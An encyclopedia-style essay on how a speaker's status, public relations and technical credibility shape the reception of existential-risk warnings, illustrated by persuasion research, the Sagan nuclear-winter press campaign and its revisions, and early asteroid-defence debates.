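# Public Relations, Status and Technical Credibility in Warnings of Existential Risk

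## Why listeners weigh a warning by who gives it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Over the past half-century, scientists, campaigners and company executives have warned governments of several such risks, including nuclear war, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Governments acted on some of these warnings and disregarded others. The strength of the evidence explains part of the difference, but listeners also consider how famous the person giving the warning is, what other experts think of them and what they stand to gain. People who give warnings know this, and many try to influence these judgments through public relations, the deliberate management of how a group and its message appear to outsiders.

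The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to establish the term "existential risk". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. A world war with conventional weapons could kill tens of millions of people and still not qualify, because humanity could recover. The boundaries of the concept are less settled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to, and asks, among other things, whether to count lost potential or lost expected value (roughly, how good the future would be on average across all the ways it might go). Most public warnings concern the clear cases, above all extinction.

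### What a policymaker can check

A minister who hears that a bridge is unsafe can send an engineer to inspect it and find out how often bridges of that design have failed. A warning of extinction has no such record behind it, because existential risk, as Bostrom put it in an interview with the journal Global Policy, "has never happened in all of human history". For the same reason, nobody can point to an earlier case that they predicted correctly. Waiting doesn't settle much either, because if a government acts and the disaster doesn't happen, outsiders can't tell whether the action prevented it or the danger never existed.

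Specialists can check parts of a warning, such as the orbit of an asteroid, the smoke from a burning city or the behaviour of an AI system in a test. But judging that work takes years of training, and a minister may have only an hour for the subject. A minister who asks another specialist for a second opinion then has to decide whether to believe that specialist too.

The elaboration likelihood model, a standard account in psychology, explains when people judge a warning by its speaker. According to LMU's textbook chapter *Persuasion, Conformity, and Obedience*, people with the motivation and the ability to process a message attend to the strength of the argument. People who lack either one go by outward markers such as the speaker's appearance, social status and manner of speaking.

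Motivation affects how much listeners rely on their impression of the speaker. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), subjects read a persuasive message containing either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Subjects who expected to discuss the topic at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability had no effect on them. This suggests that a good case can persuade motivated listeners even if they dislike the person making it. But Chaiken's subjects could presumably follow what they read, whereas a legislator who cares a great deal about extinction may still be unable to tell a good climate model from a bad one.

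### Status and technical credibility

Credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker, based on how competent, honest and well-meaning the speaker seems. An audience needs to see more than one of these qualities. LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Source* quotes the communication scholar O'Keefe, who says that experts who mislead and sincere people who don't know the subject are both unreliable guides.

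Technical credibility is credibility among specialists, which a speaker earns by making claims that survive their scrutiny. Status is social standing, such as from a prize, a post or fame, that gets a speaker a hearing before anyone examines the argument. A Nobel laureate in chemistry has the status to get a hearing on asteroids without any technical credibility on the subject, while a junior astronomer whose orbital calculations have withstood years of checking by rivals may lack the status to get a meeting.

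People confuse status with technical credibility because the two often begin with the same work. A scientist does good research, specialists recognise it, and a prize follows. The prize adds to the scientist's status on every later subject, but the specialists' trust applies only to the field where the scientist earned it. Status is therefore some evidence of competence, but it becomes weaker evidence the further the subject is from that field.

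Listeners also consider a speaker's motive. A speaker has a vested interest if being believed would bring them money, power or standing. For example, a laboratory that would receive new funding has a vested interest, and so does a campaign group that would grow.

### How much the name matters

The classic experiment on source credibility compared identical articles under different names. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on questions then in the news: over-the-counter antihistamines, the feasibility of an atomic submarine, the causes of a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. Some students read the submarine article under the name of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime atomic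 bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, while others read the same words under the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Each article also came in two versions, one for and one against, so that the trusted names appeared on both sides of each question.

Five days earlier, the students had filled in what they thought was an unrelated opinion survey, giving their views on the four questions and rating a long list of sources. Of those who rated them, 93.7 per cent considered Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3 per cent considered *Pravda* trustworthy. The students answered the opinion questions again straight after reading, and once more four weeks later. Only 61 attended all three sessions, which gave Hovland and Weiss 244 readings for the main analysis, half attributed to trusted sources and half to distrusted ones.

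The measure was net change, the share of readings after which a student moved towards the article's position minus the share after which a student moved away. It was 23.0 per cent for trusted sources and 6.6 per cent for distrusted ones. The students learned the facts about equally well in both cases, averaging 3.36 and 3.26 right answers out of four, so they had taken in what they read from distrusted sources such as *Pravda* but were less inclined to believe it. Even among students who already agreed with an article, 71.7 per cent thought its conclusion justified when it was attributed to a trusted source, against 51.2 per cent when it was attributed to a distrusted one.

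The effect varied a lot by topic, though. On submarines, Oppenheimer produced a net change of 36 per cent and *Pravda* produced none. On the future of cinemas, a movie-gossip columnist slightly outdid *Fortune* magazine. Each figure is based on about 30 readings, so the columnist's small lead means little, but submarines and steel clearly account for most of the average gap.

Over the next four weeks the gap closed. The net change for trusted sources fell 10.7 points to roughly 12 per cent, while the net change for distrusted sources rose 7.4 points to roughly 14 per cent. Psychologists call the delayed gain the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss favoured the explanation that readers forget the content at the same rate whoever wrote it, but stop connecting it with its author before they forget it. They then no longer have a reason to reject what a distrusted author wrote.

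In the experiment reported in *Source memory for advertisements*, people rated product claims as less credible when the claims were labelled as advertising, but the label had much less effect at a later test. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same reasoning to warning labels on fake news, since a reader may remember the story but forget the label.

The sleeper effect, in which a message outlasts its source's bad reputation, may not help a discredited campaigner. Hovland and Weiss chose sources who could plausibly have argued either side. They expected no sleeper effect where a speaker and a cause are so closely linked that thinking of one brings up the other. Many people who warn of extinction are known for little else, and their critics will keep repeating their names. The students in the study also had to read what they were given. Outside a classroom, people choose what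 to read and may ignore a speaker without status.

On average, credible sources have a modest advantage in changing listeners' attitudes. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, that found a difference in attitude change of 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations straight after exposure. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 64 to 66 per cent of people who heard the credible source would end up above the average of those who heard the less credible one. The advantage varies with what listeners already know and how firmly they hold their views. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found conditions in which high credibility increased persuasion, made no difference or reduced it, with the listener's initial opinion as an important factor.

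Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found in 1966 that a speaker with low prestige persuades better when he argues against his own interest than when he argues for it. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a criminal in their experiment who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. He had low status and an obvious reason to want weak courts. A listener who looked for a selfish motive behind his argument couldn't find one, and had to consider that he might mean it.

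### A worked example with invented numbers

The criminal's argument is close to the idea that economists and biologists call a costly signal, a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would be unlikely to make and which is therefore evidence of sincerity. Resigning from a well-paid post to speak freely is an example. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much such an act might raise a listener's confidence that the speaker is sincere. Every number here is made up for illustration.

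Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that some danger is real. An expert with nothing to gain either way would warn with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not. In 10,000 such situations, the danger is real in 100, and the expert warns in 90 of them. It is not real in the other 9,900, and the expert warns in 990 of them. Of the 1,080 warnings, 90 are correct, so after hearing one the listener should put the probability that the danger is real at 90/1,080, or about 8 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for a speaker who profits from alarm and for one who loses by giving the warning.

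| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 8% |
| Profits from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 1.5% |
| Pays to warn | 0.3 | 0.01 | about 23% |

A warning's effect on the listener's belief depends on how many times more likely the speaker is to warn when the danger is real than when it isn't. This ratio is 9 for the neutral expert, 1.5 for the profiteer and 30 for the payer. How often the speaker warns when the danger is real matters much less on its own. The profiteer is just as likely to warn of a real danger as the neutral expert, but the listener learns almost nothing from the profiteer's warning because the profiteer would probably have given it even if there were no danger.

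Even so, the listener's belief rose from 1 per cent to 1.5. A vested interest makes a warning less informative, but a critic who says "they profit from this, so it isn't true" is wrong to conclude that the warning is false. Listening only to speakers who would suffer for giving a warning is also a mistake, because such a speaker stays silent in 70 of the 100 cases where the danger is real. A government that waited for somebody to sacrifice a career before taking a warning seriously would miss most real dangers.

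The example makes the payer look more reliable than the sacrifice alone justifies, because a costly act is direct evidence of sincerity but not of accuracy. Suppose the payer is exactly as good a judge as the neutral expert, becoming convinced of the danger with probability 0.9 when it is real and 0.1 when it is not, and that one convinced person in three goes through with the sacrifice. The chances of a warning are then 0.3 and about 0.03. The ratio is 9 again, and the listener ends up at 8 per cent, the same as with the neutral expert. On these assumptions, the sacrifice only removes suspicion about the speaker's motives. Getting to 23 per cent requires a further assumption, that the cost deters people with poor grounds more than people with good ones. This must sometimes be true, since anyone about to give up a salary has a reason to check their work. But sincere followers of doomsday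 preachers have sold their homes on poor grounds.

The example also treats each warning as independent evidence, but ten experts who trained together and read the same three papers do not supply ten separate pieces of evidence. A probability alone also does not determine what a policymaker should do. Bostrom argues that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value, and if so, a belief of 1.5 per cent might justify a great deal of action. But a policymaker who accepted that argument without reservation could be persuaded to act by anyone who described a sufficiently terrible outcome. Listeners therefore still need some way to judge which speakers to believe.

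### The trade-off

People giving a warning are therefore in an awkward position, because what wins a wide audience tends to annoy specialists. A simple claim fits into a news item or a ten-minute meeting, certainty sounds like competence to someone who can't check it, and a famous name gets the meeting. Specialists want the error bars, the assumptions and the cases where the model fails, and they want other specialists to review the work before anyone holds a press conference. But review takes months, and caveats give a busy listener a reason to put the matter off.

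A speaker who addresses the public still needs credibility with specialists, because a policymaker who takes a warning seriously will usually consult some of them. If they say the speaker exaggerates, the policymaker should assume a higher false-alarm rate. In the invented example, raising the neutral expert's rate from 0.1 to 0.3 means that a listener who hears the warning should put the probability of danger at about 3 per cent instead of 8. This holds even if the danger is real, and the higher rate also applies to the speaker's next warning. Researchers have separately tested, in experiments on climate scientists, whether openly advocating a policy does similar damage. A speaker who keeps every caveat and waits for every review avoids the charge of exaggeration, but by then the decision may have gone the other way.

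## Nuclear winter: a press campaign that ran ahead of the published science

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to chill the Earth and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Five American scientists calculated the effect in 1983. One of them, the Cornell astronomer Carl Sagan, had presented the television series *Cosmos* and was so famous that comedians parodied him. He announced the result in a Sunday newspaper supplement almost eight weeks before the journal *Science* published the paper, because he thought the warning was too urgent to delay.

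### How burning cities could cool the planet

A nuclear explosion over a city would set fire to buildings, fuel stores and plastics across a wide area. Heat from the fires would carry sooty smoke upwards. Rain would wash out some of the soot, but soot that rose above the rain clouds into the stratosphere could stay there for years and spread around the globe. Soot absorbs sunlight strongly but lets most of the Earth's heat escape as infrared radiation, so the ground beneath it would cool. Cold, darkness and drought would kill crops, and people would starve in countries that no bomb had hit.

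In 1982, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated that smoke from a nuclear war would at least halve the sunlight at noon and might cut it a hundredfold, but they did not calculate temperatures. Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan did so in *Nuclear winter* (1983), and people call both the group and the paper TTAPS, after their initials. The group had worked on Martian dust storms, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts, and Turco had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years, so they had technical credibility on much of the problem.

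The TTAPS baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of the explosive power aimed at cities and industry. Levi and Rothman (1985) explain in *Nuclear winter*, a Physics Today article, how the group estimated the smoke. TTAPS assumed that 228,000 square kilometres of outer city districts would burn and that the fires would consume 1.5 grams of fuel per square centimetre, about 3.4 billion tonnes in all. It also assumed that 4.5 per cent of this fuel would become fine smoke and that rain would remove a quarter of the smoke, leaving 115 million tonnes in the air. Smoke from city centres, forests and smouldering fires brought the total to 225 million tonnes.

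Nobody knew any of these factors well, and the errors multiply. When Levi and Rothman combined their own ranges for each factor, the total came out anywhere between 4 and 318 million tonnes. The effect on daylight varies even more steeply. The fraction of light that gets through an absorbing layer is e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of smoke overhead. At the TTAPS value of about 1.6, the smoke would let through roughly 20 per cent of the light from an overhead sun. At a tenth of that value it would let through 85 per cent, and at three times that value less than 1 per cent. (Dust and a lower sun would dim the light further, and the TTAPS paper gives average light levels of a few per cent of normal.)

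For many wars of several thousand megatons, the group calculated that land temperatures could reach −15 to −25 °C, and the largest fall was about 35 °C. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* later gave these land temperatures as falls of 15 to 25 °C in the global average.

The model was one-dimensional. It tracked heat and light up and down a single column of air that represented the whole Northern Hemisphere, and it assumed that smoke covered the hemisphere evenly from the start. It left out winds and oceans. Oceans hold a great deal of heat, and the group estimated separately that they would reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent in mid-continent and 70 per cent on the coast. The assumption of even smoke also exaggerated the cooling, because real smoke would have gaps that let sunlight through. Leaving out the tendency of smoke to warm in sunlight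 and rise had the opposite effect. In a later simulation of a July war, this process left ten times as much smoke in the air after three weeks.

### From the review meeting to *Science*

In April 1983 other scientists examined the calculations at a closed, informal meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Sagan then submitted the paper to *Science*. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell 2023), a University of Chicago master's thesis, describes the campaign that followed. Sagan organised a conference in Washington for the end of October and enlisted the public relations firm Porter Novelli. The firm promoted the conference, recruited artists to depict a frozen Earth, and arranged a satellite link with scientists in Moscow.

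Sagan's article appeared on 30 October in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. The conference opened the next day, Halloween. Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* reports that Sagan told the scientists and reporters there he wished he had only a ghost story for them. *Science* published the paper on 23 December.

The cost of the campaign is uncertain. Russell Seitz, one of the theory's most persistent critics, put the firm's retainer at $80,000. Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, a hostile 1985 article, dates the hiring to April 1983 and gives a total of $100,000, citing an interview with the firm's chairman, Jack Porter. Both figures could be right, since the retainer may have been only part of the bill. Porter's figure is better evidence because it comes from the firm, though it too was reported by an opponent of the theory.

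Scientists outside the group had seen the work at the closed meeting in April, and Smithsonian magazine reports that *Science* had accepted the paper before Sagan went to the public. Reason's writer therefore goes too far in comparing a publicity campaign that starts before publication to stock-market manipulation. But most specialists had not been at the meeting. In the eight weeks before publication, a climatologist asked for comment by a reporter would probably have had to judge the claim without being able to look up its assumptions.

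### What Sagan told Parade's readers

In his *Parade* article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) wrote that in the baseline war land temperatures would drop to −25 °C everywhere except on narrow strips of coast, and would stay below freezing for months. This figure was for a planet without oceans. If oceans reduce the mid-continental cooling by 30 per cent, temperatures there fall by about 25 °C instead of 35 °C, leaving the land about 10 °C warmer than he said. Crops would still be lost because the land would remain far below freezing, but the group had already made this correction and Sagan left it out.

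His claim about small wars was weaker. He wrote that 100 megatons exploded over cities would bring cold and dark "almost as severe" as those from 5,000 megatons, and that the threshold for nuclear winter was very low. Levi and Rothman examined how TTAPS had got this result. The bombs would have to fall on the centres of about 1,000 cities with a combined population of more than 500 million. For this case alone, TTAPS had also doubled both the fuel per unit area and the share of each city that counts as centre, and more than doubled the smoke from each tonne burned. Together these changes multiplied the smoke nearly tenfold.

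Without these special assumptions, the attack would have produced about 14 million tonnes of smoke. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory simulated almost exactly that amount, a tenth of the smoke from the baseline city fires, and found that only a few spots on the globe cooled by a few degrees. Readers of Parade had no way to know that the article's most surprising claim depended on these assumptions.

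Sagan did give caveats, though some critics say he gave none. He told readers that nobody can test nuclear war by experiment, and that the group might have left out something important that would make the effects more modest. But he also wrote that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results and that only "points of detail" remained in dispute. The amount of smoke was uncertain by a factor of dozens, which is more than a point of detail. Andrew Revkin, who covered the theory as a young journalist, later described the initial publicity to Retro Report as "kind of self-assured".

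### Reasons for and against going early

Sagan believed that nuclear war was the greatest threat facing humanity, while some officials in the Reagan administration thought the United States could win or at least survive one. A paper in *Science* would have reached few voters. *Parade* reached more than 10 million Americans according to *Smithsonian* magazine, or 80 million readers according to Powell. Scientists had taken warnings about nuclear weapons directly to the public before, as with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955.

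Sagan's fame also protected colleagues who had done more of the technical work. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at a NASA research centre whose director feared antagonising the administration, and Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections. Smithsonian magazine cites the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, who knew all five authors, as saying that Sagan was not a major contributor to the science.

Sagan also argued that scientists' usual caution was out of place with billions of lives at stake, since understating a real danger could do far more harm than overstating a false one. This is a good reason to tell a government about an uncertain result, but not to make the result sound more certain than it is, because a government weighing a small chance of an enormous loss needs to know roughly how small the chance is.

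Critics objected just as much to the policy that came with the science. In Foreign Affairs that winter, Sagan (1983) called for cutting the world's arsenals to a small percentage of their size, and cited the TTAPS paper as still "in press". He put the threshold for nuclear winter at between 500 and 2,000 warheads. The model was weak support for such a precise-looking ceiling on arsenals, because it was so new and its small-war result depended on raised inputs. Sagan had also opposed the arms race for years, so a sceptical listener could suspect that he had found the answer he wanted.

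People also drew opposite policy conclusions from the same hypothesis. Reason's writer argued that it strengthened the case for aiming at military sites instead of cities, for building newer weapons and for Reagan's proposed missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative.

### "Nuclear autumn", Kuwait and the Academy

*Nature* was an early centre of the scientific criticism. Its editor, John Maddox, titled an article of 1 March 1984 "Nuclear winter not yet established". The same issue carried Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984), *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, a three-dimensional simulation in which continental interiors could fall well below freezing within days in any season. Maddox had reason for doubt, since the three researchers had assumed the amount of smoke and held it in place. But they were an independent group with a better model,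 and they had broadly agreed with TTAPS. In 1986 the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel complained in *Nature* that the field lacked scientific integrity. The publicity had clearly provoked some of this anger, though the model's defects would have drawn criticism anyway.

Some of the criticism was no more careful than the Parade article. Reason's writer wrote that smoke from Hamburg's wartime firestorm rose no higher than 10 kilometres and that nuclear smoke was very unlikely to reach the stratosphere. That same year, Levi and Rothman gave an estimate of 13 kilometres for Hamburg and described two new models in which sunlight carried smoke far higher.

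The most damaging revision came from scientists who had helped support the theory. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider (later known for his remarks on balancing honesty with effectiveness) published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 1986. In their model, which included oceans, winds and rain, a July war cooled northern land by about 10 to 15 °C on average. They considered the chance of a global apocalypse vanishingly small, and the milder result became known as "nuclear autumn". A fall of 10 °C in July would still destroy many crops, although the name made it sound harmless. Revkin told The World (2016) that the prospect was still just as frightening.

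Four years later, the TTAPS group reviewed the subject in *Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990). They restated their original estimates as average land coolings of 10 to 25 °C, with 30 to 35 °C in continental interiors. The newer models gave average midsummer coolings of 10 to 20 °C. These average ranges overlap, so part of the dispute between the two camps was about what to call similar amounts of cooling.

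The estimate would have fallen even without the publicity, since anyone who added oceans to the model would have found less cooling. But Sagan had given millions of readers the figure of −25 °C, so an ordinary correction looked like a retreat. If the first estimate had appeared only in a journal, few people outside the field would have noticed the revision.

The Kuwait forecast damaged Sagan more directly. In January 1991, with Iraqi forces threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells, he warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer countered on television that the smoke would stay low and rain would soon wash it out. The Iraqis set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and cooled the area around the Gulf by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and it did not disrupt Asian harvests.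 In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes and admitted that he had not stressed the uncertainty enough.

The error here was in the physics, and publicity made it more damaging. Forecasts of nuclear winter can't be tested without a nuclear war, but the Kuwait forecast was tested within months, in front of the same public. Burning wells scattered over a desert differ from a burning city, where fires can merge into one powerful updraught, so the result didn't refute nuclear winter. But it showed that Sagan could be too confident about how high smoke rises, one of the main uncertainties in the theory. This gave listeners a fair reason to think that more of his warnings would be false alarms.

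In 1992 Sagan fell short of the majority he needed for election to the US National Academy of Sciences. The nuclear winter campaign probably lost him some votes, but the ballot was secret and there is little evidence to show whether the campaign changed the result. Opponents said that his research did not merit election, while supporters suspected envy of his fame. Some colleagues had doubted him for decades, and Harvard had refused him tenure in the 1960s, long before *Cosmos* or the Parade article. The Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal in 1994, which suggests that its members did not uniformly object to his public work.

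Sagan's opponents made the dispute personal. The columnist William F. Buckley Jr. called him "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me". The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, argue that supporters of the missile shield attacked Sagan because his findings threatened their project. His fame made him easier to attack, but they would have had the same motive to attack a less famous spokesman.

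### What Washington and Moscow did

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), published by a Johns Hopkins laboratory that does research for the Pentagon, is the fullest review of the policy record. Sagan and other scientists, including dissenters, testified to Congress several times in 1984 and 1985. Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to review the science and its policy implications, then asked for a second report in 1986. It also required the government to discuss joint studies with the Soviet Union. Between 1983 and the early 1990s, more than 25 researchers carried out eleven comprehensive studies, some funded by the Defense Nuclear Agency and other federal bodies. Even a critical retrospective from the Independent Institute reports that the Defense Department took the hypothesis seriously and spent millions on it.

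It is harder to say how much of this the campaign achieved. The campaign surely increased the attention, but officials had started to take an interest without it. Congress had held a hearing in September 1982 in response to Crutzen and Birks, who had no public relations firm, and the government was funding research on the atmospheric effects of nuclear war before Sagan went public.

The attention changed little in American nuclear plans. In a 1985 report, the Pentagon accepted that the climate might suffer but concluded that this only strengthened the existing policy of preventing war by deterrence. In a newspaper interview that February, Reagan compared the danger to the snowy summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the 1810s. He also used nuclear winter to justify his missile shield. The official Soviet position was that scientists had adequately proved the effect. But Leon Gouré, a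 political scientist who testified to Congress, saw no public sign that it had altered Soviet strategy or civil defence, and the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet government was using it for propaganda.

The wider public doesn't seem to have become more afraid either. Three weeks after the Parade article, 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. Powell found in opinion surveys from the decade that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling by then.

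Some scientists nevertheless credit nuclear winter research with helping to end the arms race. According to a Physics Today article written forty years after the 1985 Geneva summit, the findings helped motivate Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to cut their arsenals and to declare that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But Reagan had used almost the same words in a radio address in April 1982, a year and a half before the Parade article.

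The evidence that nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev is stronger. Smithsonian magazine reports that he mentioned Sagan to Reagan in 1988 as a major influence, and he said in a 2000 interview that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He may have preferred to credit science rather than a failing economy, and he could have learned of the models from Soviet scientists rather than from an American magazine. Still, he had no need to raise the subject. Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on either government's arms reductions. That seems right, although it leaves room for a modest influence on Gorbachev.

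Official interest then faded. Scouras and colleagues attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals, persistent uncertainties and the mixing of science with politics. The press campaign contributed to that mixing, but large nuclear wars had also come to seem unlikely, and interest in all nuclear questions fell at the same time.

### Where the science stands

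Research revived in 2007, when Toon, the climatologist Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They calculated that explosions over cities totalling a little more than one megaton would cool the globe by 1.25 °C for years and cut rainfall by 10 per cent. This gives some support to Sagan's claim that a small war could harm the world's climate, though the calculated cooling was not close to a full nuclear winter. For a war between the United States and Russia, the same researchers calculated that the global average temperature would fall by 7 to 8 °C. About half of that cooling would remain after a decade, whereas the TTAPS group had expected the cold to last for months.

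These results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, studied an India–Pakistan war scenario for which earlier researchers had calculated 1.6 °C of cooling. The team used the same climate model but also modelled the fires in detail. Less soot rose high enough, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the simulated fire was unlike a mass fire in a dense South Asian city. A group at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, then found more cooling than Los Alamos had, though it faded sooner than the earlier researchers had calculated. The disagreement is mainly about how much fuel a city contains and whether its fires would merge into a firestorm, which were already major uncertainties in 1985.

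In *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to The Scientist, the scientist Thomas Malone claimed that an international study by 300 scientists had resolved the issue in 1985. Few specialists would say so now. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies assessment that Congress commissioned in 2021, identifies major uncertainties and missing data at every stage from explosion to climate. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), an Arms Control Today article on the report, is subtitled "Scientists Are Divided". The National Academies committee did not assess radioactive fallout. It recommended that government agencies support projects in which different groups run their models on the same cases. At the launch, speakers urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National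 Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

Press coverage still goes further than some of the studies it reports. Piacente's *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (April 2026) described a University of Exeter simulation of a nuclear conflict on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, average temperatures fell by about 1 °C in the Northern Hemisphere and by up to 5 °C in Russia in the first year, and the disturbance lasted around six years. The researchers assumed 5 million tonnes of soot, a figure used in earlier studies of limited war, so their work cannot help settle how much soot would actually rise into the atmosphere. Piacente also called the fallout reaching the Southern Hemisphere a global public health problem. Yet Rambler's *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины* gives the study's largest accumulated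 dose for distant countries as 0.9 millisieverts, well below natural background radiation.

Toon is due to lecture on the subject at Stanford on 13 October 2026. The announcement, CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), warns that deaths from environmental change and social collapse could approach the world's population. It also describes the deaths from environmental change as "difficult to predict" and says the lecture will cover the uncertainties, from the choice of targets to how crops respond.

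## Asteroid impacts: overcoming ridicule and suspicion of weapons laboratories

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had found far more iridium than usual in a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. Dust from such an impact would have blocked sunlight much as smoke would in a nuclear winter. Morrison writes in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth* that Brian Toon of the TTAPS group later used much the same software to work out how big an impact must be to have global effects.

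Asteroids had hit the Earth before and could do so again, but officials found the idea funny. In early 1993, Time's *Look Out* quoted a congressional aide who recalled a "high giggle factor" when Congress first heard proposals for defending the Earth. The subject sounded like science fiction, and nobody had ever seen an asteroid destroy a city.

### A plan with a price

At the start of the 1990s Congress nonetheless asked NASA for two studies, one on finding dangerous asteroids and one on deflecting or destroying them. David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, chaired the first, which produced *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), named after a project in an Arthur C. Clarke novel. The report proposed six 2.5-metre telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and $10 million to $15 million a year to run. They would find nearly all the large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit in about 25 years,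 instead of the several centuries it would take at the existing rate of discovery.

Morrison's group concentrated on asteroids more than a kilometre wide, because an impact of that size could harm the whole world. It rejected a proposal to look for much smaller ones with lasers and orbiting sensors, which it considered unnecessary and far too expensive.

A search reduces the risk from undiscovered asteroids without moving any of them. Chapman (1998), in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*, put the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact at about 1 in 300,000 per year, or 1 in 10,000 over thirty years. If astronomers found 90 per cent of the large asteroids and showed that none was on course to hit, the thirty-year risk would drop to 1 in 100,000, all of it from the undiscovered tenth. Astronomers can count the asteroids, and any specialist with the observations can check an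 orbit, whereas most existential risks allow nothing comparable.

### Teller and the four-metre asteroids

The second study began with a workshop at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in January 1992. Its organiser, John Rather of NASA, invited many former colleagues from the weapons laboratories, added a few astronomers at the last minute and kept the press out. Morrison (2003) described the meeting from notes that he and the astronomer Clark Chapman had made. The dominant figure was Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and lobbied for Reagan's missile shield.

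The workshop opened with a report by Teller's protégé Lowell Wood, who claimed that any asteroid more than 4 metres wide would get through the atmosphere and explode on impact. He estimated that this happened about once a year and killed hundreds of people a year on average. The historical record shows no deaths on that scale. Morrison and the geologist Eugene Shoemaker told the workshop that such small objects never reach the ground intact. Nobody challenged them, but most of the weapons scientists then presented ways of shooting down 4-metre asteroids. Some astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that these were about the size of a ballistic missile.

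Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) concluded in *The Impact Hazard* that impacts below 10 megatons posed virtually no risk. That was a little too reassuring. In 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with much less energy than that, injuring more than a thousand people, mostly through broken glass. However, it killed nobody, and it was five times as wide as Wood's asteroids.

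For the largest asteroids, Teller suggested a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet developed. The Soviet Union had dissolved only weeks earlier. Time reports that some participants leaked to the press that they suspected scientists from the missile-defence programme, whose projects were shrinking, of using asteroids as an excuse to revive their jobs.

The weapons scientists had a vested interest, but so did the astronomers, who were asking for $50 million for telescopes. The content of Wood's claim is a better reason for suspicion. If a survey finds a large asteroid decades before it would hit, nobody needs missiles on standby. Small asteroids that astronomers can spot only days ahead would require interceptors ready to launch, so Wood's error favoured the kind of work his laboratory did.

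Opponents of nuclear weapons spent the summer of 1992 trying to keep any mention of the weapons out of the workshop's report. Then astronomers warned that Swift–Tuttle, a comet about 10 kilometres wide, might hit the Earth in 2126. They soon withdrew the warning, but Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who oversaw the report, told Time that the warning had ended the worst of the disagreement. The report came out in November with compromises on both sides.

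The two groups met again at Erice in Sicily in 1993. Pete Worden, the Air Force colonel who organised the meeting, invited reporters and leading critics of the missile shield. The participants agreed that a survey was needed. Their statement, *The Collision of an Asteroid or Comet with the Earth* (1993), also gave a more plausible reason to worry about small asteroids: a government might mistake one exploding in the air for a nuclear attack.

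Teller wanted to test nuclear explosives on real asteroids, and nearly everyone else was opposed. After a long argument, they agreed on a sentence that began "Many of us believe" and said that building and testing such systems could wait until a specific threat appeared, though according to Morrison, "many" meant almost everyone except Teller.

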